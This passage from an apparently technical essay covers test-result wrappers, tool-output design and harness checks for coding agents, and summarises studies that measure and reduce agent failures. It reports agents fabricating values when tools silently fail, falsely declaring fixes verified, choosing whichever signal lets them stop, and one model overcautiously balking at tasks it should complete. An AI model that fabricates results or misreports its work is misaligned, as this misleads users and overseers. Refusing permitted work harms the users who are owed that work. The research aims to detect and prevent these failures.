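| `tests` | pytest's machine-readable report | Taking a run of one test, or none, for a run of twelve |
| `failure` | The same report | Blaming a test known to be unreliable without reading the message |
| `log` | The wrapper's own record of what it cut | Taking part of the log for all of it |

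The `result` field needs more than two possible values:

- **PASSED:** pytest ended with 0, at least one test ran, none failed and the counts add up.
- **FAILED:** at least one test failed, and the exit code agrees.
- **NO TESTS RAN:** the number of tests run is zero, whatever the exit code.
- **UNCLEAR:** the signals disagree, for instance because all twelve tests passed but pytest ended with code 6. The record then names the conflict.

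A separate value for a run with no tests would have helped the Copilot agent that took a 0 from `ctest` for a pass. Similarly, the broken question tool that returned "User has answered your questions:" followed by nothing could have returned "no answer received".

To get the right exit code, the wrapper has to save it before another program replaces it:

```
pytest > test-run.log 2>&1
code=$?
```

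The first line sends all of pytest's output, including error messages, to a file. The second stores pytest's exit code. The wrapper can then shorten the log without affecting the exit code. Turning on `pipefail` is simpler and works with `tail`, but it doesn't fix `pytest | grep FAILED`, because `grep` exits with 1 when it finds no matches, so a clean run still returns 1.

The wrapper should take the counts from a machine-readable report if the test runner can write one. Counts taken from the summary line only repeat it, so they add no independent evidence.

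Human factors research supports this layout. The exit code is labeled with the program it describes, whereas operators at Three Mile Island had to guess what the relief-valve light measured. Putting the failure next to the counts follows Wickens's proximity principle, and stating the overall result saves the agent several steps of interpretation. Researchers could test whether agents benefit as people do by using the two records as the cluttered and clear displays in the crossed experiment on test logs.

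### Long output and error messages

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, published in September 2025, gives similar advice based on the company's experience. It recommends returning only information that helps the agent decide what to do next, and replacing cryptic identifiers with meaningful names. Error messages should include what to change. If a tool cuts its output short, it should include instructions for getting the rest, for instance with several narrow searches. At the time, Claude Code limited tool responses to 25,000 tokens by default.

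The article also suggests letting the agent choose between a short and a detailed response. In one example, the short response took 72 tokens and the detailed one took 206, but the short one left out identifiers that the agent would need for some later calls. Anthropic found no single best format and advises developers to test their own tools. The article doesn't report the effect of each recommendation separately.

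Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, warns that tool definitions and results can take up more than 50,000 tokens before the agent reads a request. *Seeing Like an Agent*, an outside summary of an April 2026 article by Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar, says the article's main principle is to fit tools to what the model can do, which developers learn by reading its outputs and experimenting.

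Length matters partly because harnesses often replace long output with an index, and agents may not open the right file. On their chemistry questions, Zhang and colleagues tested a harness that pasted in the simulator's report if it had at most 100,000 characters and gave an index otherwise. GPT-5.2 then missed the report entirely in 5.3% of runs, compared with 60.3% when it always got an index, and its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 67.9%. That matched its accuracy when the harness always pasted in the report. GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 55.5% to 61.8%. A harness that saves every result to a file may therefore cause easily avoidable errors.

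A program can also extract the answer. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM Research's open-source add-ons for agents. One of them prompts a language model to write a short Python function that finds the needed value in a long, structured response. Across 15 models and about 1,300 queries, this improved results by 16% on average compared with having the model read the response directly. But the function can still pick the wrong field, and an agent that receives only the extracted value is unlikely to notice.

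A more structured interface doesn't necessarily help an agent finish its task. In a small pilot with one model, *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) compared tools described in prose with tools that had a formal schema. The schema reduced badly formatted calls, but the agent completed none of the tasks in any condition.

An agent may also respond badly to a clearly marked error. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave open-weight models a temporary error that they should have handled by repeating the call. When the error stayed inside the tool result, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases.

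They then built a layer that restates the error in a new user message, with an instruction to retry, change the call or stop. On a benchmark with explicit errors, the layer raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Some of this gain comes from the instruction, not only from where the message appears. On 24 tasks that mixed visible failures with silently corrupted data, the layer made no measurable difference.

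### Making the agent declare a failure

If a tool returns `[REDACTED]` under `status: ok`, a wrapper that trusts the flag will label the result a success. Sethi and colleagues therefore added an instruction to the deployment prompt that required the model to begin its answer with either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. The instruction told the model to write FAILED if the tool had returned no usable value, for example if it had returned an error, a null, a redacted placeholder or unreadable text.

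They compared this with two instructions that told the model to verify the result but gave it no failure state to declare. The last two columns show how many of the 688 questions changed from a dishonest answer to an honest one, and how many changed the other way.

| Prompt | Dishonest responses | Became honest | Became dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment prompt alone | 14.10% | | |
| With the required status line | 0.87% | 92 | 1 |
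| "Verify" replaces "use the returned value" | 4.51% | 73 | 7 |
| "Verify" added to "use the returned value" | 6.54% | 67 | 15 |

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs to be told what it can do instead of answering. This is plausible, since the weaker prompts asked for a check without saying what to do if it failed. But the status-line instruction also said what counts as a failure, which may have contributed to the result. They chose this instruction from five candidates using half of the 16 business domains and confirmed it on the other half. The failure types were the same in both halves, and the instruction named most of them.

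The status line also reduced dishonest responses with the standard prompts of three agent frameworks. The rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI on the held-out domains, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex, and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents. These reduced rates were still four to seven times the rate with the researchers' own prompt.

A program can read the line and block or flag the answer before it reaches the user. When the model declared FAILED, the judge rated 99.69% to 99.89% of its responses honest. When the model omitted the line, it fabricated a value in 45.8% to 49.1% of responses, so a program should also treat a missing line as a warning. The line covers only the retrieval, and some responses correctly declared FAILED but then gave a false explanation.

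The test contained no good data, so we don't know how often the status line would lead the model to reject good results. If 50 of every 1,000 tool results were unusable and resembled the ones in the test, the status line would prevent six or seven dishonest answers. If it also led the model to reject 1% of the 950 good results, the model would withhold nine or ten correct answers. That tradeoff might be worthwhile for bank balances but not for restaurant opening hours.

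### Checking the result before the agent sees it

Sethi and colleagues also propose converting unsignalled failures into signalled ones before they reach the model. For example, a wrapper could check that a balance is a number and return `status: error` if it isn't. They expect this to reduce dishonest answers because the model handled signalled failures well, but have not tested it.

Woo and colleagues cite a study of a similar idea, in which a monitor attached a note to the tool result. The note named the condition that the result violated and the tools available for recovery. Average success across four models rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. Because the note included recovery advice as well as a warning, the gain can't be credited to the warning alone.

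IBM's toolkit includes a Silent Error Review, which uses a language model to catch failures too varied for a fixed rule, such as a response with HTTP status 200 and a message that the service is under maintenance. The model receives the user's request, the tool's response and, optionally, a description of the tool. It rates the request as accomplished, partially accomplished or not accomplished, and the agent can use that rating to decide what to do next.

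Wright and colleagues tested the review on a benchmark of database queries. The review nearly doubled one measure of success, the share of queries that the agent fully or partially accomplished, averaged across the benchmark's subsets. The agent also needed fewer steps. Wright and colleagues don't report how often the review rejected a good result. They give "No results found" as an example of a silent failure, but it may be the correct answer to a query. A reviewer that sees only the request and the response may be unable to tell a silent failure from a correct empty result.

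### Instructions to doubt a tool

A plausible wrong answer, such as the name of a former chancellor, will pass any format check. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* tested three instructions that might make agents more sceptical of such results. The first was to compare the result with what the agent already knew, the second to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, and the third to tell the user about conflicts. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for accuracy when the tool was right, and the second is for how often agents adopted a false result. The last three columns show the change from the first column in percentage points. All figures are averages over six models.

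| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2% / 75.4% | −3.3 / −7.8 | 0.0 / −5.4 | −0.9 / −3.4 |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | −4.4 / −9.7 | +1.8 / −3.8 | −1.7 / −1.0 |
| Code executor | 99.8% / 40.2% | +0.2 / −9.0 | +0.1 / −9.8 | +0.1 / −1.6 |

Comparing worked best against false search results and summaries, but it also reduced accuracy when the tools were right. Let *q* be the share of search results that are wrong, and suppose that adopting a false answer is as bad as losing a correct one. Comparing is then worthwhile only if

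7.8*q* > 3.3(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* > 0.30.

The threshold for sub-agents is about the same. Few people would keep using a search tool that was wrong 30% of the time. Nearly all the loss in search came from one model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. Developers should therefore test the instruction on their own model before ruling it out.

The instruction to verify reduced accuracy little or not at all on average, but its benefits varied. It cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption of wrong code results from 60.4% to 31.3%, yet Qwen3-30B adopted more of the false summaries with the instruction than without it.

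The researchers also labelled each false search result with its supposed reliability and told the agents to take the label into account. Agents adopted 70.3% of the false answers labelled "low" and 74.9% of those labelled "high", compared with 75.4% with no label. Without that instruction, the labels had no statistically significant effect, so a warning may achieve very little unless the agent is told to use it. All the labelled results were false, so the test doesn't show how much accuracy agents would lose if a correct result carried a "low" label.

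Even the best training method the researchers tried on web search reduced adoption by at most 4.7 percentage points, and accuracy on correct results fell by 1.7 points in that case.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a pass

An agent that expects or benefits from a pass can explain away even a clearly marked failure. Clearer instructions can reduce this kind of bias. They did so for GLM-5.2 in Yang's medical experiment, but they did not eliminate the gap between alcohol and vaccination.

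| Instructions | Gap in verdicts, alcohol minus vaccine | Gap in average odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88 points | 0.41 |
| Stated that the aim was the total effect | 72 points | 0.33 |
| Also called the visits and medicines "post-exposure" | 54 points | 0.15 |

Clearer instructions shrank the gap in the agent's estimates by nearly two thirds, but the gap in its verdicts by less than two fifths. Yang didn't try the clearer instructions on the dataset with no real effect.

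GPT-5.6 Sol, which the labels affected least, often applied a fixed analytical rule regardless of its intermediate results. Other agents might benefit from being given such a rule. In the shop, the agent or its user could write down before the run that the fix passes if pytest exits with code 0, at least twelve tests run and none fails. The wrapper would then check this condition, so the agent could no longer go by the exit code in one run and the summary line in another, depending on which let it stop.

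An agent can still choose a condition that is too easy, such as running only `test_discount`, so it is better if the user or the project sets it. The condition may need to change later, for example because the test itself is wrong. The wrapper should then keep both versions so the user can see that the agent changed it after seeing the result.

The condition should also include how many times to run an unreliable test. The table compares three rules for `test_discount`, using the same failure rates as before (20% for right code, 95% for wrong code) and assuming independent runs.

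| Rule | Accepts right code | Accepts wrong code | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run once | 80% | 5% | 16 |
| Rerun after each failure, up to five runs | Nearly 100% | 23% | 4.4 |
| Always run three times and accept two passes | 90% | 0.7% | 124 |

If the wrapper runs the test three times, whether or not the first run passes, and takes the majority result, it treats passes and failures equally. It accepts more correct code than a single run would, and far less incorrect code. This takes two extra runs, or one if the first two agree. These improvements don't hold if the same problem, such as a database that is down, affects every run.

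### A completion check run by the harness

A harness can also test an agent's claim to have finished. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used an automated process to improve the harness around DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the agent said it had finished, the original harness asked it to confirm, and stopped if it did. The process added four checks at this step.

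The first check required the agent to supply a verification command and the exit code it expected. The harness ran the command itself and compared the codes. The second check flagged cases where the user's task had explicitly named a command but the agent had run only an alternative. The third reran the agent's verification command through a separate interface. The fourth flagged cases where the agent had relied on a single way of reading a source.

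The fourth check came from a task in which agents had to read settings from an image. One agent treated its reading of a blurry number as established, but running the same text-recognition command again could only repeat the same mistake. The check was to use a different method, such as enlarging part of the image.

With the first check alone, the success rate on 100 hard terminal tasks rose from 56.75% to 57.75%. With all four checks it reached 64.00%, and the share of tasks that the agent solved in all four attempts rose from 37% to 51%. The process had used these tasks to choose its changes, which may exaggerate the gain. On a separate set of 89 tasks, all four checks together raised the success rate from 72.2% to 75.3%. Wang and colleagues measured completed tasks, not false claims, so their results don't show how many false successes the checks prevented.

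Each check could block the agent only once, so an agent that persisted could still finish. The agent also wrote the command for the first and third checks. If it has misunderstood the task, its command may test for the wrong thing and return the code the agent expects. A test command taken from the user's request is more independent, and hidden tests written by someone else are more independent still.

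The harness may also keep no record of earlier failures. In one run with GPT-6-sol, a test of a scheduling service failed because the program rejected the time "24:00", but the agent later declared its fixes verified. The harness typed commands into a shared terminal and read back the screen, so it had no exit code for each command and no list of failed checks. The automated process proposed keeping such a list and removing a failure only after the same check had passed on the current files.

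To guard against misreports, the harness could copy the final test record into the message the user receives. The agent could still misdescribe the result, but the user would see `1 failed` next to its claim that all tests passed.

### The cost of warnings and wrappers

A good check can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. About 80% of the warnings from Shuyang Zhang's simple web-page checks are correct when one page in five is unusable. When only one page in a hundred is, the same detection rate of 86% and false alarm rate of 6% reduce that share to

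(0.86 × 0.01) / (0.86 × 0.01 + 0.06 × 0.99) ≈ 13%.

People who get seven false warnings for every real one may stop reading them. Operators at Three Mile Island had a similar problem, with dozens of alarms that were always lit. An agent might also start ignoring warnings during a long task, because the earlier false ones are still in its prompt, and it would be right to give the next one little weight. Developers can limit the problem by interrupting the agent only for reliable checks and recording weaker evidence without demanding a response. Agents can also be too cautious. A strict instruction made Claude Opus 4.7 balk at *AgentAbstain* tasks that it should have completed.

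A wrapper can also make mistakes. One that searches a log for "failed" will raise a false alarm at "12 passed, 0 failed". Woo and colleagues' layer adds no advice when it can't classify an error, and their tests included texts that mention errors but should not trigger it. Wang and colleagues found that the fourth completion check was also meant to catch conflicting readings, but that this part of its code could almost never run. A wrapper should therefore always give access to the original output, and its developers should test it on both known failures and known successes.

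A wrapper that suits one model may not suit another. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6-sol the harness with DeepSeek's four checks, its success rate rose from 50.25% to 52.75% on the 100 hard tasks but fell from 78.65% to 75.84% on the other 89.

Better records also take up more space. The improved test record is only two lines longer than the original, but a record of 300 failing tests has no room for every error message beside the summary. The wrapper could report the full counts, group failures that share an error message, show one example from each group and include the number of failures left out.
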